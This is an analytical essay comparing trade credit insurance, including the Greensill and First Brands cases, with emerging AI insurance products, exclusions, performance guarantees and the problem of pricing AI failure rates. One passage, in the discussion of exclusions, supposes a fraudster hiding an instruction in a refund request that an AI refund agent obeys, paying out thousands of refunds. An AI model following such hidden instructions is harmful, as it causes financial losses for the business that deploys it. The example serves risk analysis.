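In an invented example, the order is worth €100,000, monitoring costs €1,000, and the insurer charges only enough to cover its expected costs. There is an 80% chance of good news, which puts the risk of default at 2%; a 10% chance of worrying news, which puts it at 20%; and a 10% chance of bad news, which puts it at 60%. The average risk is 9.6%.

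Under a non-cancellable policy with no deductible, the manufacturer receives €100,000 whether or not the distributor pays, so it ships even after bad news. The insurer does not monitor, because monitoring would change nothing. After paying the €9,600 premium, the manufacturer has €90,400.

A deductible could make the manufacturer more careful. Leaving aside the cost of running short of cash, which the full model includes, the manufacturer ships only if

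β × deductible ≤ r − r₀

If the seller could sell the parts elsewhere for €85,000, it should refuse to ship at a 20% risk of not being paid. An insured seller would refuse only if its deductible were more than €75,000, because 20% of €75,000 equals the €15,000 it gives up by selling elsewhere. A firm that bought insurance because it could not afford a large loss would then bear most of the loss itself. A deductible that high also gives the insurer less reason to monitor, since it has less than €25,000 at stake.

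In the cancellable version, the policy has no deductible, and the insurer refunds the €3,250 premium in full if it cancels. After good news, the expected claim is €2,000, so the insurer keeps the premium and the risk. After worrying news, the expected claim is €20,000, so the insurer cancels. The manufacturer then bears the whole risk, so it sells elsewhere for €85,000. This is the right decision, and the manufacturer makes it without a large deductible.

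The refund has a rough parallel in policies whose premium depends on turnover. A seller that stops supplying a buyer generally stops paying premium on those sales, so the insurer loses some income when it withdraws the limit.

But the insurer gets no share of the profit on a sale, so it may cancel too readily. Suppose the parts would fetch only €70,000 elsewhere. After worrying news, shipping to the distributor is still worth €80,000 on average, so the manufacturer should ship. The insurer cancels anyway, because giving up €3,250 saves it an expected €20,000. The manufacturer must then ship without insurance or sell the parts elsewhere for €70,000.

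Yang, Bakshi and Chen describe how Total Security Systems, a small British supplier, lost its cover on a £100,000 order in 2009. The company thought the buyer was unlikely to default but turned down the order rather than ship uninsured.

In this situation, a non-cancellable policy can be better. A deductible just above €50,000 would stop the manufacturer from shipping after bad news but not after merely worrying news. The table gives the manufacturer's expected income after the premium under each contract, assuming that the manufacturer can absorb the deductible without extra financing costs and never ships after the insurer has cancelled.

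| Contract | Parts worth €85,000 elsewhere | Parts worth €70,000 elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-cancellable, no deductible | €90,400 | €90,400 |
| Cancellable, no deductible | €94,400 | €91,400 |
| Non-cancellable, high deductible | €94,400 | €92,400 |
| Deductible required in the last contract | over €75,000 | over €50,000 |

Non-cancellable cover therefore suits a seller that has poor alternatives and can afford a large deductible. A maker of custom parts might be such a seller. A seller with ready alternatives but little cash does better with cancellable cover.

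Better data can make an insurer too quick to withdraw cover. In Yang, Bakshi and Chen's model, cheap monitoring lowers premiums, which also lowers the refunds an insurer pays when it cancels. They suggest that this may help explain the growing interest in non-cancellable policies after the 2008 recession. They also find that a mixed contract, in which the insurer can withdraw only part of the cover, can work better than a fully cancellable one.

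The paper then considers a seller that cannot verify the insurer's information. An insurer could exaggerate a buyer's problems to discourage a delivery, so the seller would ignore its warnings. Cancelling cover is more believable because the insurer must pay a refund. This favours cancellable cover, especially when the insurer relies on private reports from other suppliers.

The model's largest omission is probably that the buyer makes no decisions. A real distributor that loses its credit limits may have to pay its suppliers in cash, which can push it into the default that the insurers feared. The danger is greater when insurers withdraw limits across whole industries, as they did in 2008–09. The model also leaves open whether withdrawal could work for AI, where a deployer may have no quick replacement for the system it uses.

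### Greensill and the authority to issue a policy

Everything so far assumes a valid policy, issued by someone with the authority to issue it and based on truthful information. The parties in the Greensill litigation disputed all of this.

Greensill Capital provided supply chain finance, paying suppliers early and collecting from their customers later. Thawley (2026) reports in *Credit Suisse Virtuoso SICAV-SIF v Insurance Australia Limited (Expert Report)* that two Credit Suisse funds bought notes backed by debts from these transactions. Trade credit insurance was supposed to protect the notes if the debtors failed to pay. Greensill entities held the policies, so the investors relied on insurance arranged by the group that had sourced their notes.

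The policies named Insurance Australia Limited (IAL), part of Insurance Australia Group (IAG), as the insurer. S&P Global reported that IAL had written the cover through an underwriting agency, BCC Trade Credit. An underwriting agency issues policies on an insurer's behalf, within limits the insurer sets. IAG owned half of BCC until the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine acquired the agency in 2019.

Tokio Marine said that Greensill had fraudulently misrepresented facts that mattered to the underwriting, and it regarded all the policies as void, according to Insurance Insider's *Tokio Marine*. The company began investigating in 2020 and traced the problem back to at least September 2018, Claims Journal's *Japanese Insurer Tokio Marine Says Greensill Obtained Policies Fraudulently* (2022) reported. Credit Suisse replied that the policies were valid. Tokio Marine had an interest in treating them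 as void, since it would then pay no claims on them.

The insurers' own checks are harder to establish. Insurance Business' *Federal Court keeps Greensill trade credit database copy confidential in privilege ruling* says that Tokio Marine's Australian management company learned in June or July 2020 of an "underwriting incident" involving BCC's head of trade credit, and then hired lawyers. If Tokio Marine's dates are right, the discovery came about 21 months after the first misrepresentation, and in that time the ordinary controls had either missed the problem or failed to stop it.

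The standard policy from The Bond & Credit Co. (BCC), *Trade Credit Insurance Whole of Turnover*, had the usual safeguards. Its contents page lists clauses on cancellation, the seller's own share of losses and the seller's duty to manage credit. Greensill's policies may have had different terms, but in any case such clauses control the policyholder and do little to stop an agency from committing more of the insurer's money than it should. IAL in effect alleged that BCC had done this when it denied that BCC had authority to issue the policies.

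The insurers eventually stopped the cover by declining to renew it. According to *Court refuses last-minute trade credit extension*, two policies providing US$4.6 billion of cover were due to expire on 1 March 2021. Greensill asked a court in New South Wales to keep them in force, arguing that a letter of 1 September 2020 had not given it the required 180 days' notice. The two dates are 181 days apart, so the argument presumably depended on when or how the notice took effect. The court refused, and Greensill collapsed that month.

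In the lawsuits that followed, the defendants also criticized the investors' own checks, arguing that Credit Suisse entities were partly responsible for the losses. One question for the expert witnesses was whether a reasonable investor would have let Greensill arrange the insurance without taking that step itself. Another investor, White Oak, blamed the broker, Marsh. At the opening of an English trial, White Oak's lawyers said it had relied on misleading statements about the cover (Dourou, 2025, *Marsh Blamed For $143M Loss On Greensill As Trial Opens*).

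The Australian cases ended in 2026 without a full trial. IAG (2026) announced in May that it had settled claims by Greensill Bank's administrator with a face value of about A$4 billion. Claims Journal's *Insurance Australia Group Settles $2B Credit Suisse Lawsuit Over Greensill Collapse* (2026) reported the settlement of the A$2.8 billion Credit Suisse claim on 25 September, which averted most of a five-month trial. White Oak's claim of about A$170 million was the last to settle (Wood, *IAG settles final Greensill proceeding*, 28 October 2026).

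All three settlements are confidential, and the claims' face values are a poor guide to what the insurers paid. IAG expected no material effect on its 2027 results from the Credit Suisse deal. Sellers (2026), in *Marsh picks up the biggest share of Greensill bill*, reported that Marsh, the broker, was paying most of that settlement. Investors waited more than five years for money from policies meant to protect them against late payment. Because the cases settled, the Federal Court will not decide in them whether Greensill deceived the insurers or whether BCC had authority to bind IAL.

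### Fraud by a buyer and invoices that never existed

A trade credit insurer can be liable even when the buyer has committed fraud. BCC was also the insurer in a much smaller case, in which the Australian trade financier Thera Agri Capital had advanced about A$7.3 million to the commodities group Phoenix. Phoenix collapsed in April 2020, and Global Trade Review's *Insurer ordered to pay Australian financier in Phoenix collapse row* describes Thera as the victim of a fraud by Phoenix. A judge ordered BCC to pay A$7.2 million. BCC lost its appeal by two judges to one, despite significant variations in the transaction documents, according to Global Trade Review's *BCC loses appeal over denied payout to trade finance lender*.

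Tokio Marine's allegations against Greensill are different because they concern fraud by the policyholder rather than the buyer. An insurer that accepts the risk of a buyer generally accepts that the buyer may be dishonest, but not that the policyholder may have lied to obtain the policy.

First Brands, an American maker of car parts, filed for bankruptcy on 28 September 2025, and prosecutors later brought fraud charges involving $2.3 billion of fabricated receivables, according to *First Brands $2.3B Fraud (2025)*, a newsletter account by Bawa (2026). The charges are not proof, but they describe a kind of fraud that cannot be detected from a credit grade.

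The effect on a trade credit insurer would depend on what its policyholder had bought or sold. (This is an inference from ordinary policy terms, not an account of claims on First Brands.) A steel company that had delivered real goods to First Brands and was still unpaid when First Brands became insolvent would have a normal claim, even if false accounts had led the insurer to set the limit too high.

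A lender that had bought First Brands' invoices to a large retailer would be in a different position, because the retailer would owe nothing on an invoice that First Brands had invented. Even if the retailer were solvent and its grade correct, there would be no delivery and therefore no debt to insure. Only someone who confirmed the invoice with the retailer or checked the shipping records would have found the fraud in time.

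An insurer that pays a valid claim on a failed buyer can wait years to recover part of its payment. Knauth (2026), in *Judge Rejects First Brands' Plan to Pay Down Debts by Pursuing Lawsuits*, reported that on 24 August 2026, nearly eleven months after First Brands filed for bankruptcy, a US judge rejected its plan to repay creditors by suing insiders. An insurer that had paid the steel company would normally take over its claim against First Brands and wait with the other creditors.

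## What AI cover is on sale, and how close is it to trade credit insurance?

A trade credit policy specifies whose failure it covers and up to what amount, but most insurance that might pay for AI losses does not mention AI. Trout and colleagues think the vast majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from this silent cover in companies' existing policies. A company that relies on silent cover may not find out whether it is insured until it makes a claim.

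A hypothetical online retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. It bought the agent from a developer, which built it on another company's foundation model. If the agent describes the refund rules wrongly, a customer may sue, as Moffatt did. If the agent sends refunds to people who are not owed them, the retailer loses its own money. To cover such losses, the retailer could rely on its existing insurance, buy a liability policy written for AI, or insure the agent's performance against an agreed standard.

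### Insurers remove AI from ordinary policies

Existing policies are becoming less reliable cover for AI harms, at least in the United States. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the wording on which most US insurers base their commercial general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims for injury and damage. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI. The widest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 applies to a business's products and completed work.

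CG 40 47 could remove cover for a wrongful death suit, or for a complaint about false statements like the one Wolf River Electric brought against Google. It would not affect a claim like Moffatt's, because he lost money without suffering any of the injuries that general liability insurance covers. A business would look to its professional liability policy to cover such a claim. But according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability policies and for those that protect company directors. The exclusion's definition of AI goes well beyond generative systems.

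State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites reporting by The Information. The Washington think tank CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026 (*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states, Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

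Despite that title, a filing record doesn't show that any customer's policy contains the exclusion. Sixty insurers with one approved form in each of 40 states would produce 2,400 records before any of them had added the exclusion to a customer's contract. CSIS notes that AIG, for example, has obtained the right to use an exclusion but told regulators it has no current plans to do so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start using their new forms soon. The filings are good evidence that insurers want the option to use exclusions, but much weaker evidence of how many businesses have already lost cover.

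Where an insurer does use the ISO clause, the argument will often be about the phrase "arising out of". The clause excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects a new generation of disputes over what that includes. Suppose a factory uses AI to summarize an accident report. The summary leaves out a broken machine guard, a manager relies on the summary, and the same machine later injures a visiting contractor. The broken guard caused the injury in the ordinary sense, and the manager could have read the full report, but the insurer can still argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

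The definition of generative AI is also open to argument. ISO's version includes any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a run of defective products. A court would have to decide whether passing a product counts as a "response". If it does, the exclusion would apply to a lot of factory equipment as well as to chatbots.

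Some insurers use even broader wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one exclusion for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use" of generative AI by the policyholder. Because this exclusion applies to "alleged" use, a claimant might remove the policyholder's cover by asserting, even wrongly, that AI was involved. CSIS makes the same criticism of Berkley's wording.

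Trade credit insurers mostly avoid arguments about what caused a loss, because they pay whether the buyer failed through a recession, bad management or a dishonest director. Their exclusion for disputed invoices does lead to lawsuits, but a court can settle those by deciding whether the buyer owes the money, whereas a dispute over AI cover may require it to decide how much a piece of software contributed to an accident.

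Some British insurers are writing AI cover into their main commercial policies, while US insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. The British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. In the United States, ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions specifically for AI agents, CSIS reports.

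### Liability policies written for AI

A US company that loses cover through an exclusion may have to buy it back from a specialist. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), no "admitted" product replaced what the exclusions removed as of August 2026. An admitted insurer holds a licence from the state and generally uses policy forms that the state has reviewed. If it fails, a state guarantee fund usually protects its policyholders, at least in part, which customers of other insurers usually can't count on.

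The best-known specialists are Armilla, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Testudo. Armilla launched its policy with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer in April 2025. The policy pays legal costs and liabilities when an AI system fails to perform as intended and causes damage, for example through a hallucination. In January 2026 Armilla raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation (Armilla, 2026).

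AIUC, based in San Francisco, offers up to $50 million in cover, and its policyholders include the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 to medium-sized and large businesses that deploy generative AI. Its policy covers lawsuits filed while the policy is in force (CSIS).

All three are underwriting agencies, as BCC was in the Greensill affair, so other insurers bear most or all of the risk. Armilla says its backers are Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex. A large policyholder therefore has the same reason as Greensill's investors had to check that the agency has authority to commit the insurer to the amount on the policy.

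Trout and colleagues say the AI policies on sale are expensive and often narrow, with limits one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest deployments will need. A policy's limit usually has to cover all of a company's AI claims for the year. By comparison, Atradius's limits on some individual buyer groups exceed €1 billion.

The new policies also have exclusions. Armilla and Chaucer sell a package with at least $25 million of cover for AI liability and $10 million for cyber losses, in which the AI policy pays only if no cyber event has occurred (Chaucer). Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a refund request, and the retailer's AI agent follows it and pays out thousands of refunds. Insurers could disagree about whether this was a hacking incident or an AI failure. The package has rules for dividing such a loss, but a retailer with policies from two unrelated insurers might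 have to argue with both over who pays.

AXA XL, which added generative AI to its cyber policy in October 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not users of services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an underwriter can examine the training data and testing when the policyholder controls the model, but struggles to do so when someone else built it. Trade credit insurance, by contrast, exists to cover the failure of a company that the policyholder does not control.

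### What insurers claim to cover

The market may be narrower than the number of new products suggests. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure its breadth in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 threats, such as hallucination, deepfake fraud and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy), with 14 AI products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. This gave 1,430 pairs of a threat and an insurance item. Three people separately reviewed the public material on each pair, with AI models helping to find sources, and then resolved their disagreements in discussion.

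| Public position on the threat | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position found, or not applicable | 969 | – |

The 52.7% is based on what insurers publicly claim to cover. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might say something different. They warn that a count based on policy wording would find substantially less cover.

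Their treatment of exclusions also affects the result. They counted the ISO clauses as excluding only the three threats that the public wording directly captured, but counted 39 for one of Berkley's exclusions. If ISO's "arising out of" is as broad as Berkley's wording, there could be 36 more exclusions. Assuming those combinations had no position before, the covered share would fall to 48.9%, so the apparent majority depends on how courts apply that phrase to generative AI. The count also gives one start-up's policy the same weight as a clause that any US insurer using ISO forms can adopt.

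An earlier analysis by the broker Aon, which CSIS reproduces, found much less cover. It compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight ordinary types of corporate insurance, and found cover available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in nine and excluded in 90. Many of those 90 probably involve policies that were never meant to cover that kind of loss. Neither analysis measures how much of a typical company's AI risk is insured, because neither weights threats by how often they cause losses or how large those losses are.

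Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products expressly covered model drift, which caused none of the recorded incidents, but only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may still cost businesses money without appearing in these records, since a model that slowly gets worse seldom makes the news. The mismatch probably also arises because insurers prefer to cover what they can measure. In their public material, AIUC claimed to cover 44 of the threats and Armilla 30, while Munich Re's aiSure, which pays if a model falls short of an agreed measure of performance, covered only 12.

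### Performance guarantees

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold this kind of cover since 2018, when it insured a model for detecting fraud (Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*). In the original form, an AI developer guarantees its product's accuracy to customers. If the product falls short, the developer must compensate them, and Munich Re covers that payment.

Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, now sells aiSure with Munich Re and offers up to €15 million of cover, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A single Coface underwriter can approve the same amount on one buyer. The guaranteed threshold is written into the policy, and Mosaic's head of AI underwriting gave three examples: a property valuation within 10% of the eventual sale price, a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects, and a fraud detector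 that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

A guarantee on a single valuation works rather like an invoice. If the model values a house at €300,000 and it sells for €250,000, the parties know on the day of the sale that the estimate was 20% too high. A guarantee to find 98% of fraud is harder to check, because no single missed fraud breaks it. The parties have to count over many transactions and wait for the missed frauds to come to light.

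The developer of the retailer's refund agent might guarantee that no more than 1% of refunds will be wrong. Suppose that in one month the agent issues 100,000 refunds averaging €40 each, and 3% of them are wrong. If the guarantee pays for errors above the threshold, the retailer receives:

(3% − 1%) × 100,000 × €40 = €80,000

The retailer still bears the €40,000 cost of the first 1%. In this respect, the guarantee resembles excess-of-loss credit insurance. Under an ordinary trade credit policy, the insurer would pay its percentage of every wrong refund from the first euro. An AI insurer has good reason not to cover expected mistakes, because every large system makes some, and the retailer would be paying the insurer's costs on top of losses it was going to bear anyway.

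Other guarantees pay out without calculating the customer's loss. TWAICE, a company whose AI estimates the health of electric car batteries, promised customers eight times what they had paid if an estimate was off by more than 2% (Carrier Management, 2022). Such a claim is quicker to settle than one for actual damage, but the payment may be far more or far less than the customer lost.

Munich Re does not require a customer to prove legal liability. Similarly, a seller with trade credit insurance has to show that an undisputed debt is still unpaid after the waiting period for protracted default, but not that the buyer was careless. A performance threshold also removes the need to prove fault, provided the parties agree on how to measure performance. If a policy paid a retailer for wrong refunds, somebody would still have to decide whether each refund was wrong, and the retailer would have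 some reason to find more of them.

Other policy wording leaves more room for dispute. Munich Re's *aiSelf* describes cover for a bank that replaces its property valuers with its own AI. Before the switch, the bank relied on professional indemnity insurance to protect it against overvaluation. Under the new cover, Munich Re pays if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made, so to settle a claim, the bank and insurer have to agree on what a human valuer would have done.

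Models can also become less accurate without any change to the software. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish a change in the data a model receives from a change in what counts as the right answer. If the retailer starts selling in Portugal, its agent will receive requests unlike those the developer tested. If the retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, the agent may go on approving refunds that would have been correct the week before. In both cases the agent misses its threshold because of the retailer's own decision. In trade credit insurance, an unpaid invoice is much easier to attribute to the buyer.

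One form of AI cover comes very close to credit insurance. MKIII sells credit unions a model that predicts which borrowers will repay, and Munich Re's *aiSure* says the cover includes losses from prediction errors and "shifts in borrower behavior". If a recession makes more borrowers default than the model predicted, Munich Re may be paying for much the same event as a credit insurer. The borrowers are credit union members instead of business customers, but in both cases they have no contract with the insurer.

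### What insurers ask for in return

Trade credit insurers ask sellers to declare their sales, request credit limits for buyers, follow agreed credit procedures and report late payment. AI insurers' demands have similar purposes, although some are proposals from Trout and colleagues that are not yet common practice.

Applying for AI cover usually begins with a questionnaire. CSIS reports that underwriters at the Lloyd's insurer Beazley already ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues would ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, whether customers deal with it directly, and who in the company is responsible for it. They warn that applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. A trade credit insurer can check answers about a buyer by using its registration number to find filed accounts and court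 records, but there is no comparable public record for the retailer's refund agent.

Certification is meant to make insurers less dependent on an applicant's word. AIUC ties its insurance to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it launched alongside the cover. Fortune (2025) quoted AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist as saying that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk and that insurers can often enforce the steps needed for a certificate. This is plausible if AIUC loses money when a certified system fails. But AIUC is an underwriting agency, and the insurers behind it pay most claims, so the strength of its incentive depends on how much its own income falls after a year of heavy claims.

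The closest thing to certification in trade credit insurance is the requirement that sellers follow agreed credit management procedures. Those procedures cover only the policyholder, and a separate team grades the buyer. An AI audit has to check both the company's procedures and the system's safeguards. Atradius and Coface also keep selling separate from assessing risk. A company that writes the standard, ties insurance to it and earns income from the policy lacks that separation unless someone independent carries out the audit.

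Insurers also want evidence of performance. Munich Re examines how a developer trains, updates and monitors its model, then uses past results to estimate how often it will underperform. Mosaic requires records that compare earlier predictions with actual outcomes (The Royal Gazette). This evidence resembles a buyer's payment history, and a new model, like a new company, has little of it.

Because an AI system can change quickly, one test is not enough. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating performance evaluations and red teaming about every quarter, with a full audit each year. Some standards already require quarterly tests. Atradius reviews its significant buyers at least annually, and sooner if it receives important news. The timetables are fairly similar, but the costs differ. Atradius can review a buyer without the buyer's help, using information it uses for many policies, while a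 quarterly test of the refund agent requires access to the agent and may be useful for only one policyholder. The tests would also have to predict losses well enough to justify their cost.

Logs are the AI equivalent of invoices and delivery notes. Trout and colleagues want records of tests before deployment and of incidents afterwards. A seller keeps its invoices anyway because it needs them to get paid, but a record of why an AI agent approved a refund exists only if the retailer or developer decided in advance to keep one.

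Human approval closely resembles a credit limit. The retailer might let its agent issue refunds of up to €200 and require an employee to approve anything larger. Atradius likewise lets many sellers approve small buyers themselves but makes the larger decisions itself. But Atradius's underwriters work for the insurer, which will bear most of the loss, while the employee who approves refunds works for the retailer and may have a long queue of them to clear by the end of the day.

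An insurer also needs to know when a system changes. Trout and colleagues suggest checking how a company controls new versions, and getting information from the foundation model provider about the model version in use. Going to the provider makes sense because a retailer may never learn that the provider has changed the model its agent runs on. A trade credit policyholder must report bad news about a buyer soon after learning of it, but a similar duty to report model changes would not help much in that case.

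Munich Re's pricing comes closest to trade credit practice. According to Leung and colleagues, the price of aiSure depends on volume, each guarantee has its own limit, and the developer reports regularly to the insurer. A trade credit insurer also charges by turnover, sets a limit on each buyer and expects regular declarations. If the retailer's agent handled twice as many refunds, the premium could rise, as it would for a manufacturer that doubled its sales.

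### Who takes the buyer's place?

AI insurance has several candidates for the role that the buyer plays in trade credit.

In some ways, the foundation model provider is the obvious counterpart to the buyer in trade credit insurance. It has no contract with the retailer's insurer, and thousands of other policyholders may depend on it. But it makes few promises that it could break. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and AI suppliers typically give no performance warranty, according to CSIS. A grade for the provider would also be less informative than a grade for a buyer. A distributor that becomes insolvent stops paying nearly all its suppliers, whereas two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates because their instructions and safeguards differ. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of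 these upstream models for now, which would remove from cover the event that most resembles a provider's default.

The insurer tests the AI system, but the system cannot owe anybody money. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal rejected the idea that a chatbot could be responsible for its own actions. An insurer that has paid a claim cannot recover anything from a refund agent, so for insurance purposes the agent is more like the manufacturer's parts than the distributor that bought them.

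A liability policy covers the policyholder for failures of its own service, a case that trade credit insurers exclude. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo mainly sell liability cover, so the most active part of the new market is also the least like trade credit insurance.

The remaining party is the developer, the company that sold the retailer its agent. The comparison with trade credit insurance is much closer here, but how close depends on who holds the policy. The table shows the arrangements.

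| Cover | Policyholder | Whose failure leads to a claim | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade credit insurance | Seller | Buyer | An undisputed debt and either insolvency or protracted default |
| AI liability insurance | Usually the deployer | The deployer's own AI service | Harm to someone else for which the deployer may be liable |
| Developer's insured guarantee | Developer | The developer's own product | Performance below the guaranteed level |
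| Own-loss cover for a purchased system | Deployer | The developer's product | A loss from performance below the agreed level |
| Own-loss cover for a self-built system | Deployer | The deployer's own product | A loss from performance below the agreed level |

The developer's guarantee is the oldest of the AI products. It resembles trade credit insurance in that the retailer is compensated for another company's failure according to an agreed measure. But the developer holds the policy, which makes the arrangement more like a letter of credit, which the buyer arranges to reassure the seller. The developer has good reason to cooperate with the insurer, because it wants the guarantee to help sell its product. The retailer depends on a policy it did not negotiate, as Greensill's investors did. If the developer gave Munich Re false test results, the insurer might treat the policy as void, leaving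 the retailer with only the developer's own promise.

The closest match is therefore own-loss cover for a deployer that bought its AI system from another company. This is an inference from how the products work; insurers do not describe them in these terms. Munich Re sells own-loss cover for self-built, purchased and fine-tuned systems. If the retailer bought this cover for its refund agent, the retailer would hold the policy, suffer the loss and claim because another company's product had missed an agreed standard. The developer would be in the distributor's position. An insurer could also assess a widely sold agent once and use the result for every business that deployed it, which is how trade credit insurers spread the cost of grading buyers.

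If the retailer had built the system itself, the same policy would lose most of its resemblance to trade credit insurance. The insurer would be covering a company against its own mistakes, with no third company to assess and nobody to recover the money from.

Even when a retailer has bought its agent from a developer, the retailer's insurer may recover little of what it pays out. Suppose the retailer pays the developer €60,000 a year, loses €500,000 through wrong refunds and claims on its policy. If the developer's contract caps its liability at 12 months' fees, as OpenAI's does, the insurer can recover at most €60,000 from the developer. A trade credit insurer that takes over a €500,000 invoice can claim the whole debt from the insolvent buyer, even if it receives very little.

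The insurer would also need the developer's help to examine the agent. A distributor that refuses to share its latest accounts may get a lower credit limit, which gives it a reason to share them. A developer will have a similar reason to cooperate only if enough of its customers want insurance and would choose a different product if they couldn't get it.

Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI cover. Their lead author works for AIUC, which sells liability insurance, but the prediction is reasonable. Munich Re says it can insure any type of model, including generative AI, as long as it can assess the model's performance. The harder problem is agreeing on what to measure. A retailer can count wrong refunds, but it would struggle to set a performance threshold for an agent that also negotiates with suppliers, rewrites the website and advises a customer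 on whether a heater is safe to leave on overnight.

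## Can the failure rate of a deployed AI system be measured well enough to price?

A trade credit insurer knows how many buyers with a given grade failed last year, and how many paid. To price the retailer's refund agent the same way, an insurer would need to know how often such agents cause a loss and how much a loss usually costs. The public record of AI failures is a poor source for either number. Testing the agent gives better estimates, but mainly for mistakes that happen fairly often.

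### Incidents and lawsuits

The Stanford AI Index counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which collects these figures, calls them severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only incidents above high thresholds.

Few recorded AI incidents are mistakes by a deployed system, such as a refund agent paying the wrong customer. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, few of which involve businesses that deploy AI. A deepfake is usually made by somebody deliberately misusing a voice or image generator, so there may be no deployer to insure. Most copyright suits are about how models were trained, and the defendants are the companies that trained them. Anthropic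 agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one in 2025, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

Other collections have the same slant. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to sort publicly reported incidents, attributes about half of them to systems that generate video, voice or images. The share that people cause intentionally has been rising, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to the retailer's risk, fell between 2021 and 2025. A recent entry in the AI Incident Database, the public archive behind the tracker, is about a former Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to follow a woman he was seeing. The case belongs in a record of harm involving AI, but the device presumably worked as designed, so the case doesn't help estimate how often a product fails.

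Deployers' failures are also less likely to become public. A retailer that discovers a few hundred wrong refunds will probably correct the agent and tell nobody. If it does make an insurance claim, the insurer may record the loss under another heading. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz Commercial says this is because insurers count AI losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and most have no system for tracking them.

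Court records have a similar gap. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded incidents with US federal court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. A dispute over a bereavement fare, for example, would rarely reach a federal judge.

There are some early signs of deployers' losses. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters of lawyers' professional liability insurance are seeing losses rise as the profession adopts AI. Most deployers may still have lost very little so far. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's work on AI claims, thinks the confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg", but no one can tell from the records whether further losses are hidden or never happened.

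Counts of AI lawsuits depend heavily on which suits qualify. Trout and colleagues found 173 suits over generative or frontier AI, filed from 2023 to 2025, in a database kept by George Washington University. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with MIT and Testudo, counted more than 700 generative AI suits in the United States between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The extra years explain little of the difference, since generative AI was barely in commercial use before late 2022. Trout and colleagues also cite about 800 consumer suits for 2025 alone, which presumably include other kinds of AI.

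### Why a count is not a price

Suppose a database lists 50 serious failures by refund agents in one year. If the agents carried out 5 million actions that year, the failure rate would be 1 in 100,000. If they carried out 5 billion, it would be 1 in 100 million. For a retailer whose agent takes a million actions a year, at €5,000 per failure, expected annual losses would be €50,000 at the first rate and €50 at the second. If the database recorded only one in every hundred failures, both figures would be a hundred times too low.

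The cost per failure is just as hard to find. According to Trout and colleagues, public incident databases rarely if ever give exact costs. The broker Gallagher, citing the MIT tracker, says that incidents with direct losses above $1 million have become steadily more common since late 2022, but this trend doesn't give an average loss. Known losses tend to be large. Reuters (2025) mentions a deepfake scam, among the more severe incidents in the tracker, that led an executive to transfer millions to a fraudulent account. A complaint that ended with an apology and a voucher would rarely reach such a database, so the known losses would greatly overstate the cost of a typical mistake by the retailer's agent.

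An average taken from lawsuits could mislead even more. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would add $6 million to the average cost across 249 lawsuits, but a retailer that has never trained a model has no comparable exposure.

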